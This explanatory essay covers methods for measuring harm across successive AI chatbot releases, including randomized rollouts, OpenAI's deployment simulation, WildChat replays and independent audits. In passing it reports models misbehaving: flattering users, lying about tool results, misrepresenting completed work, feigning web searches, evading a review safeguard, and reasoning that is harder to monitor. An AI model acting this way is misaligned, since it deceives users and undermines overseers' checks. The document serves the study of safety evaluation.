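Technology companies call their randomized comparisons A/B tests. OpenAI has described how it used them around the time of GPT-4o. After safety checks, if OpenAI believed a new model was an improvement, it gave the model to a small number of users. It then looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and usage patterns.

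Such a test can support the decision to launch, but it's less useful for learning about harm. Wilder and Zhou (2025) warn in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that researchers often choose an outcome because a platform already records it, and ask them to explain how it relates to people's welfare. For example, a thief may well give a chatbot a thumbs-up for writing a convincing phishing email, and the person who receives the email can't rate it.

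Companies also tend to test many changes together. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes how the travel company Trip.com used AI agents to improve the model that ranks its search results. The researchers could try one version after another on recorded data. Joining several records of customer behavior into one long sequence at first made the model worse. The new design beat the earlier one only after they lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Without that extra run, they might have dropped a useful idea.

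When the improved model entered the company's standard release process, the online A/B test bundled it with many other changes. Wu and Hsieh say that they therefore couldn't determine the effect of any single change on real customers, which they call an "industry reality", and they make no claim about their model's effect online. Random assignment ruled out differences between customers as an explanation for the result, but it couldn't separate the effects of the bundled changes.

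OpenAI had a similar problem with its GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025, which made the model sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by Willison (2025). In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the rest. Tests of each change alone would miss such an interaction, and a test of only the full package wouldn't show which changes were responsible. OpenAI rolled back the whole update, which could stop the harm without identifying its cause. Separating the effects of just three of the changes would have meant comparing eight combinations, and each combination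 of training changes needs its own trained model.

### Designs that separate the causes

Companies can get more out of random assignment by choosing who receives each change, and when.

A *holdout* is a random group of users who stay on the old version after everyone else moves to the new one. Suppose the harm rate is 40 in April. Several releases later, in October, it is 35 for most users but 50 for those still on April's version. Comparing most users' rate in October with the April rate suggests that the releases reduced harm by 5. Comparing the two groups in October shows that the releases reduced it by 15, while changes in users and the setting added 10. People who join after April must also have a random chance of entering the holdout, or it will gradually become a group of long-standing users.

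Chou and colleagues recommend long-term holdouts for measuring the cumulative effect of many changes. One holdout can't separate the effects of individual releases. To do that, the developer needs a new holdout at each release, and maintaining all the old versions soon becomes expensive. Attackers also keep studying old versions, so the developer may have to patch the holdout's safeguards, and then the holdout is no longer on April's version. Users in the holdout may also leave for a rival if they hear that everyone else has a better model, much as programmers avoided METR's trial.

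In a *staggered rollout*, everyone gets the new release in random order. With three waves a week apart, in the second week the first wave has had the release for a week, the second has just received it, and the third is still waiting. Comparing the first two waves with the third gives the release's effect without mixing in the effects of that week's news. Comparing the first wave with the second shows whether harm changes as people gain experience with the release. Developers already roll out many products gradually, so randomizing the order may take little extra work. But a rollout that starts with the most trusted customers, as GPT-6 Astra's did, doesn't provide this comparison. Once the last wave has the release, there is also no concurrent control group, so the design works best for harms that appear quickly.

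A *factorial rollout* of a new model and new safeguards randomly assigns each user to one of four combinations: the old or new model with the old or new safeguards. This provides the two harm rates missing from the earlier example. The Fang trial used the same principle with three types of interface and three types of conversation.

The design is efficient if the developer wants only the average effect of each change. Every user helps to estimate both effects, so each estimate is as precise as it would be in a simple A/B test with the same total number of users. Estimating more specific effects takes more users, as it does when a trial's software changes midway. For the same precision, estimating the safeguards' effect on the new model alone takes twice as many users, and estimating the interaction takes four times as many.

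Five changes can be combined in 32 ways. The developer can test a carefully chosen half of these combinations and still estimate each change's effect and the interaction between every pair, as long as interactions among three or more changes are negligible. This design is practical for system prompts, filters and usage limits, which a developer can switch on and off for different users. It is much harder to use for changes made during training. Some safeguards, such as OpenAI's activation classifiers, work only with the model they were trained on. For these classifiers, the developer can compare each model with and without its own, but this measures the value of having a classifier rather than of replacing the old one.

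The results of even a perfect factorial rollout apply directly only to the model versions tested, so the developer has to repeat the comparison on later models. The repeated test can be small if the safeguard has worked on every previous model, but should be larger if the new model has abilities that might defeat the safeguard.

### Spillover, slow harms and withheld safeguards

Attackers can distort these comparisons by moving between accounts, a form of *spillover*. Suppose each half of a product's accounts would produce 100 phishing emails a month. The developer gives one half a classifier, which blocks 60 of that half's emails, but the attackers then get 30 of those through accounts in the other half. The protected accounts produce 40 emails and the unprotected ones 130, so the classifier seems to prevent 69% of phishing. If every account had the classifier and the blocked attackers gave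 up, phishing would fall by 60%.

Hong and colleagues could prevent most spillover because the two groups worked in separate rooms and couldn't use email or messaging apps. The developer of a public chatbot can't isolate users this way. Wilder and Zhou suggest randomizing whole groups, such as schools or hospitals, when an algorithm affects everyone in them. A developer could similarly assign a safeguard to every employee at one company and to no one at another.

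This reduces spillover within companies, but the people in a group tend to resemble each other, so each additional person provides less new information. With groups of *n* people, the developer needs more users by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. If each company has 1,000 users and *ρ* is only 0.01, the trial needs eleven times as many users. It also still misses attackers who work across companies. For determined criminals, a developer may do better to assume some spillover and report a range of effects.

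Slow harms are also hard to detect because an experiment may end before they appear. Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that, in the GPT-4o update, it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Even the Fang trial lasted only four weeks, with an average of about five minutes of use a day, which may have been too little to reveal dependence. 404 Media describes a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and found that heavier chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. It lasted long enough to observe slow changes but, as described, didn't randomly assign how much people used chatbots.

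A developer can run a longer experiment if it holds back one feature instead of a whole version. For example, it could turn off reminders to take a break for a random 1% of adult users for a year, while everyone moves from model to model as usual. This would estimate the average effect of the reminders over all the models released that year. Chou and colleagues also describe using surrogates for outcomes that take longer to appear, but a new model can break the link between a surrogate and its outcome. More flattering answers might raise ratings while making users more dependent.

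The ethical objection is that a control group goes without protection. This is serious if the developer already has good evidence that a safeguard prevents severe harm. A developer shouldn't remove its protections against biological weapons for a random tenth of users to learn how well they work. The people most at risk wouldn't be users in the experiment and couldn't consent to it.

For many other safeguards, the developer doesn't know whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Stricter filters also block harmless requests, and a person in distress may be worse off if a chatbot refuses to talk. Giving a filter to everyone at once exposes them all to an untested change and makes any harm harder to notice. The case for a trial is strongest when the developer can't protect everyone immediately, because some people have to wait anyway and a lottery is a fair way to decide who.

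A developer can reduce the risk further by comparing a new safeguard with the old one instead of with nothing, limiting the trial to less severe harms, and deciding in advance what result would end it. Statistical methods for continuous monitoring let the developer check the results daily without raising the overall rate of false alarms. Hong and colleagues avoided exposing the public to unprotected models by testing them in a supervised laboratory on volunteers who gave written consent.

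The riskiest cell of a factorial rollout is usually the new model with the old safeguards. A developer can leave that combination out of live use and study it through what Chou and colleagues call *shadow evaluation*. The developer sends the same live requests to the current system and to the riskier combination, but shows users only the current system's answers. This keeps any dangerous answers from the riskier combination away from users, but it also means the developer can't observe what users would have asked next or done with the help.

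## Replaying old conversations through a new model

A developer can also run a shadow evaluation on conversations that are already over. This is a *replay*: the developer feeds recorded conversations or tasks to a different version and looks at how it responds. The users stay constant, because the same people typed the same words before the new model existed. A grader, which is a model or person who labels outputs by a set rule, then marks each reply as harmful or harmless. If *r* is the share marked as harmful, the effect of changing the model is

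*r*(new model, old conversations) − *r*(old model, old conversations)

A change in the mix of users can't affect this difference, and as in any shadow evaluation, nobody receives the new answers.

### The same questions for every version

The simplest replay asks each version the same fixed list of questions, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did in 2023 when they found that GPT-4 had become less accurate at identifying prime numbers. Critics replied that a model's behavior can change without any loss of capability. Suppose a model can't tell whether a number is prime, and its March version always guesses "prime" while its June version always guesses "composite". On a test where 80% of the numbers are prime, its accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, although it is no worse at mathematics.

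This reply is weaker when the subject is harm, because harm often depends on how a model behaves. If a chatbot starts writing phishing emails that it used to refuse, thieves benefit whether or not it has learned anything new. The distinction between behavior and ability matters more when a developer wants to know what a model could do for someone who gets past its refusals.

OpenAI now publishes fixed-prompt comparisons with its releases, and has also used recorded failures to test repaired safeguards. Its "challenging prompts" come from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. In August 2026, OpenAI ran them on three dated versions of GPT-5.5 Instant and on the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol that was replacing it in ChatGPT. On prompts about sexual content, the original GPT-5.5 Instant avoided unsafe answers 83.6% of the time, the May version 98.9% and the June version 97.0%. GPT-5.6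 Sol scored 91.4%. The May update, which kept the name GPT-5.5 Instant, changed the score by 15 points, more than twice the change from the June version to GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in users or outside classifiers can't explain these results, because OpenAI gave every model the same prompts and ran it without its surrounding safeguards.

Hard prompts, however, don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe answers to the hard prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the rate of disallowed sexual content in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

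### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replace the hard prompts with a random sample of real conversations. They work at OpenAI, and their method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
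2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Freeze the grader for each category and count how often it flags a reply. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

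Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine mostly concerned misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had returned. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use, and people planning a crime may well prefer the temporary chats that were left out.

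Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It correctly labeled almost all of the traditional tests.

The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was frozen, meaning that the same model graded with the same written instructions before and after the release. This rules out a change of grader as the explanation for a rise or fall.

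A frozen grader still makes mistakes. Suppose it catches every case of some behavior but also flags 10 of every 100,000 replies by mistake. If the true rate doubles from 5 to 10 per 100,000, the measured rate rises from 15 to 20, an increase of a third. The forecast and the later measurement could therefore match exactly and both be wrong.

The grader's input can also change, because for the misalignment categories it includes the model's chain of thought. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Astra produced about half as many high-severity misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop may be misbehavior that no longer appears in the reasoning. That does not as easily explain why Sol tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review in 5% of cases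 and Astra never did.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release.

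The first test was whether simulation and challenging prompts could predict if each behavior would become more or less common. Challenging prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. In those nine, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three transitions between releases. Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases (92%) and the prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

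Much of the gap between simulation's 92% and the fixed prompts' 54% comes from the extremism category. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change and were wrong all three times. This is a real weakness of fixed prompts, because they can't measure further improvement once models score perfectly. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the prompts in seven. That still favors simulation, but a lead of two cases isn't much evidence about the other categories.

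Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. A high correlation is easier to get here because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates reused as predictions.

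That simple forecast was hard to beat in general. Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). These five categories show how uneven the forecasts were, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
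| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

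Williams and colleagues point out that simulation beat the simple forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most for safety, but dividing the categories this way favors simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much.

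Simulation also gave better rate estimates than challenging prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). The team corrected an error in the estimates from the prompts after seeing the outcomes, so they say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory. Another correction, to a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2, made simulation look worse against the simple forecast.

OpenAI invented this method, chose the categories, supplied the graders and holds the private data, so outsiders can't repeat the main test. The registered forecasts and the team's openness about its failures make the results more credible, but they don't replace an independent check.

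### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. For any category:

actual rate ÷ forecast = (actual rate ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ rate on GPT-5.2's conversations)

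The first factor measures how faithful the reconstruction is. If GPT-5.4 receives the same openings as in real use, it should misbehave about as often as it did then, so a factor far from 1 points to a flaw in the simulation. The second factor measures the effect of the shift in conversations, because the model and the simulation are the same on both sides. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below it, the errors partly cancel.

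Unfaithful reconstruction caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect reconstruction, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so unfaithful reconstruction must have accounted for a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem. A web search may return different pages a month later, and a file may no longer exist. Calculator hacking involves the browser, so a poor imitation of the tools could easily distort it.

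OpenAI considers it good news that this error is the larger one, because a developer can improve its simulation more easily than it can predict how users will change. That seems right for these releases, which came a few months apart and had broadly similar uses. But Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. For a release like GPT-6 Astra, which went first to vetted security workers, the change in users could easily become the larger source of error.

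Coding agents are the hardest case for reconstruction, since one task may involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. The team therefore had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 recorded tasks by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the code as it was at the time, the original tool results, a database of other tool calls and read-only access to online services. A model acting as judge then tried to tell the real continuation of each task from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

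OpenAI has since changed how it makes forecasts. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared the two simulations. If simulation halves both models' rates, their ratio is still correct. But the comparison removes only errors that affect both models equally, and the errors may differ if the new model uses its tools differently.

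The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one unchanged category in ten would look changed by chance.

OpenAI also reports that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It had good reason to improve a method that had been wrong by a factor of 21, but forecasts are useful for accountability only if someone can check them later. A developer that keeps improving its measurements has the same problem as one that keeps improving its product. Running the old simulation once alongside the new one would preserve the comparison, as with a change of graders.

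### Variation within a release

Williams and colleagues also tracked the weekly rate of each behavior during the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 releases. The median variation within a release was larger than the median change between adjacent releases. The changes between releases were larger only among the most variable categories, those above the 75th percentile.

This is a serious problem for anyone comparing harm rates before and after a launch. Suppose the rate of some behavior rises steadily from 20 to 36 per 100,000 replies during one release, then stays at 30 throughout the next. The new release looks 7% worse than the old release's average of 28, but 17% better than the old release's last week.

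Williams and colleagues warn that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments confound this analysis, so the variation can't be attributed to users alone. Some of it is probably chance. The roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5 cover about fourteen weeks, or around 14,000 a week. A behavior that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would turn up less than once in a typical week, so its weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed. The team dropped weeks with unusually few conversations, but that doesn't solve the problem for rare behaviors.

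Under all three explanations, a difference of ordinary size between two releases is weak evidence that the new model caused it, because differences that large also arise while the model's name stays the same. Replay avoids much of this problem by giving both models the same openings. The forecast still depends on which weeks the openings come from, and Williams and colleagues now think the most recent weeks may work best.

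### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

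In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real-world rates. They had not expected the correlation to be this high, because the conversations were two to three years old. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

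WildChat was least useful for behaviors involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in those categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, most of which involve tools or long tasks, so the finding that errors were larger is more trustworthy than the size of the difference. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

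One advantage of public conversations over private ones is that anyone can use them to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. They also aren't sure what the agreement with Petri means, since both methods may mostly be measuring common failures and not the serious ones that Petri is meant to find.

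Researchers could also use WildChat as a fixed reference for a long series of releases. If they replayed the same conversations through every new model with the same grader, changes in users could not explain differences between the models' rates. But the rates would gradually reflect current use less well, much as a locked health app suits its users less each year.

### What a recorded opening leaves out

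Deployment simulation generates only one reply per conversation, so users can't react to the new model. The replayed conversation also contains the old model's earlier replies, which may lead the new model to behave more safely than it would have by itself.

Suppose a new model encourages a user's delusion in 1% of replies that follow a sober one, but in 80% of replies that follow an encouraging one. If the old model almost always answered soberly, a replay of single replies will put the rate near 1%. In long conversations with the new model, the rate *p* would settle where

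*p* = 0.01 × (1 − *p*) + 0.80 × *p*

which gives about 4.8%. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, so this may matter little for most categories. But those experiments were preliminary, and an average over ordinary conversations could hide a large effect in the few that last for hours.

A developer can have a language model play the user instead. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, did this with Guardrails AI, using that company's simulator. The simulator played customers replying to each message from the bank's support agent, and it made up the results of the agent's tool calls. For four versions that the bank had already deployed, average scores from the simulated conversations correlated closely with those from real ones, though four versions are too few to establish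 much. The bank also ran live A/B tests of the candidates it chose this way. In one test, the chosen model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points. This shows that simulation can find better candidates, at least for customer service, but the bank still needed the A/B test to establish the improvement.

Tests with simulated users can also be misleading. In the August tests, OpenAI had simulated users pressure its models in long conversations about self-harm. The share of safe responses fell from 96.7% for the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Online experiments with real users found no increase in undesirable responses. Both results could be correct, since OpenAI designed the simulated users to be difficult, and few real conversations may be as difficult. OpenAI says it will investigate the disparity.

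Old conversations also contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do. If a new model can work unattended for days, people will give it jobs that no one would have given its predecessor. Any harm from those jobs will be missing from the forecast, however many old conversations are replayed.

A larger sample helps detect rare failures, but only up to a point. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including a case. Developers can oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterward, but only if they know which conversations are risky.

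The search for new kinds of misbehavior has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was common, and the team already knew about it. Their search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. They take this as evidence against any new misbehavior more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming the search never misses one with at least ten cases in the sample.

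Even a perfect replay would measure only what the model writes. It can show that a new model complies with more requests for phishing emails, but not how many emails scammers send or whether anyone believes them. A chatbot whose answers are each harmless could still leave people more dependent on it after a year, or put some of them out of work.

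## Harm rates compared across successive releases

Once people are using a new model, its developer can compare the harm rate with that of an earlier release instead of forecasting how people will use the model. The interpretation depends on who graded the answers, which conversations they graded, and which earlier release the developer chose.

### Two versions of GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on October 7, 2026. Later that month, it replaced the model with a version dated October 29 that gives shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), the two versions have the same name and safeguards. The new version scored 48.68 on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models respond to people who write about their mental health, down from 51.73 for the earlier version. It also made more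 factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures.

Both scores come from the same test, so a change in users or in the news can't explain the drop. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score has the same standard error, two equally good versions would differ by this much only about 3% of the time, so the decline is probably real.

It's less clear that the new version is more dangerous. MentalHealthBench consists of 1,215 invented conversations, and for each one clinicians wrote criteria that add or subtract points. A model can lose points for leaving out good advice as well as for giving bad advice. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* also points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, and published the results.

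Shorter answers have fewer chances to earn points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes how the company corrects for this on HealthBench, its broader set of health questions. Luna's corrected HealthBench score fell by 2.2 points, while its average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. If OpenAI used the same correction as in August, the uncorrected score fell by about 4.5 points, and roughly half of that drop came from the shorter answers.

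An average can also hide the most serious cases. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. Of these, 26.8% concerned postpartum depression, 4.5% (about fifteen) a suicidal crisis and 0.9% (about three) psychosis. A model could therefore become much worse for people with psychosis without its average score changing noticeably.

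OpenAI intended the October update to reduce flattery, which can reinforce a delusion, but Infobae notes that the company published no comparative results on flattery. The update may have made ChatGPT's health advice worse while making the chatbot safer for someone who is losing touch with reality.

### The choice of an earlier version

In October 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*). The share of responses that didn't follow the policies therefore fell from 14% to roughly 1%, a reduction of about 93%.

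The size of the reduction depends on the baseline. OpenAI's tests with simulated users may have changed since August, but if the new score were comparable with the August scores, bad responses would have fallen by 70% since the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 96.7%, and by 90% since GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.1%. A developer with several earlier versions can usually find a baseline that makes the latest version look good.

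The harm rate also depends on whether a test counts responses or conversations. The August test counted responses. If each of the 50 responses in a long conversation had an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 40% of such conversations would contain at least one bad response. Bad responses probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that share, but a single one may be enough to harm a user in crisis.

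### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. Three weeks later OpenAI reported that undesired responses had fallen by 65% to 80%. It supported the claim with three kinds of comparison:

| Subject | Fall in real use, from August's GPT-5 | Acceptable responses in automated tests, August's GPT-5 → October's | Fall according to clinicians, from GPT-4o |
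|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The headline figures come from real use, where more than the model changed. OpenAI attributes the fall in bad responses about self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model." It had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. Willison quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who said in late September that OpenAI had begun testing this routing one message at a time. Some of the improvement in real use may therefore have come from sending sensitive messages to a different model.

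The automated tests come closer to isolating the effect of the model update, because both versions were given the same conversations. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favors the new model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, but only half of those prompts are the same. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails half the time, even though neither is better overall.

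The addendum also shows larger gains on new tests than on established ones. Failures fell by 95% on a new test of emotional reliance and by 90% on a new test about delusions, psychosis and mania. The largest reduction across eleven existing categories was 58%, and failures on extremism rose slightly. OpenAI had aimed the update at emotional reliance and mental health, so larger gains there are plausible. But the company used the same written definitions of good behavior to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may partly have learned what the graders look for.

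The clinicians, whose ratings provide a check on those graders, found a smaller improvement. This may be because they compared the October model with GPT-4o, not with August's GPT-5. Disagreement among the clinicians could also explain it, since they reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. A true fall in bad responses from 40% to 10% would then look like a fall from 43% to 22%, so a 75% reduction would appear to be 49%.

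Together, the figures don't rule out that GPT-5 was at first worse than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's rate of bad responses about self-harm is set at 100, the clinicians' 52% reduction puts October's GPT-5 at 48. If that was 65% below August's GPT-5, the August version was at about 137. This isn't a proper estimate, because the two reductions come from different conversations and different graders.

### A comparison that pointed the other way

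The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested GPT-4o and the August version of GPT-5 with 120 prompts each about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. It judged 63 of GPT-5's responses harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (Landymore, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*). OpenAI replied that the test predated the October update and used the API instead of ChatGPT.

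The first objection is correct but doesn't contradict the result. CCDH compared GPT-4o with August's GPT-5, while OpenAI compared October's GPT-5 with each of those models. All three comparisons could be accurate.

The second objection means that CCDH mostly measured the models without ChatGPT's safeguards. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of changing the model, but a poor way to judge what ChatGPT's users received. If OpenAI had strengthened the app's safeguards when it launched GPT-5, ChatGPT could have become safer even if the model itself was less safe.

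The two organizations may also have counted different things as harmful. GPT-5 introduced "safe-completion", which OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes as training a model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits. Older training relied more on refusing. OpenAI's example is a question about how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, which could come from a hobbyist or a bomber. A model trained with safe-completion may give general information and withhold the dangerous part, and a strict grader could mark that answer as harmful but pass a flat refusal. According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), CCDH attributes its result to safe-completion.

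CCDH also measured whether the models kept risky conversations going, which Quinn covers in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Continuing the conversation is a bad sign when someone wants advice on hiding an eating disorder, but when someone is thinking about suicide, a clinician may want the reply to invite them to keep talking.

Chance may also have contributed. If the two models were equally harmful and the prompts were independent samples, a gap of at least 11 responses out of 120 would arise about 15% of the time. CCDH's finding is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse overall, but stronger evidence that the launch hadn't solved the problem, since about half of its answers failed.

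### Giving every model the same simulated users

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, published a much larger comparison in August 2026. It tested 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 with the same 157 simulated users, who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored more than 50,000 conversations for 14 kinds of behavior. Using simulated users lets the conversation develop differently with each model, unlike a replay of single answers.

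Transluce found that GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in 2% to 36%. It also found almost no cases in which the newest models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

The users and the grading stayed the same, so the improvement comes from the models and any filters their developers apply on the API. Developers had withdrawn the older models from their apps, so Transluce couldn't test them with the safeguards that ordinary users had, and its results don't show how much safer the apps became.

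Transluce also compared the API with the apps and found that, apart from banners listing crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. This makes API tests a better guide to current apps than OpenAI's reply to CCDH suggests. The comparison doesn't settle the dispute about August 2025, because the safeguards around ChatGPT may have been different then.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audits one model as two systems, the API and the app, and attributes the difference in their safety to the app's extra protections. An auditor who did this at each release would have figures for the old and new models both with and without the app's safeguards, which are nearly the four combinations that a factorial rollout provides. The app's safeguards may also change between releases, so the auditor would still need to know which ones had stayed the same.

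The choice of which behavior to measure affects an independent test's results as much as a developer's. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports Transluce's finding that helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appear in the same response. For example, a model may urge someone to seek help and also write the farewell note they asked for. A test that counts only referrals to a hotline would score this response as a success.

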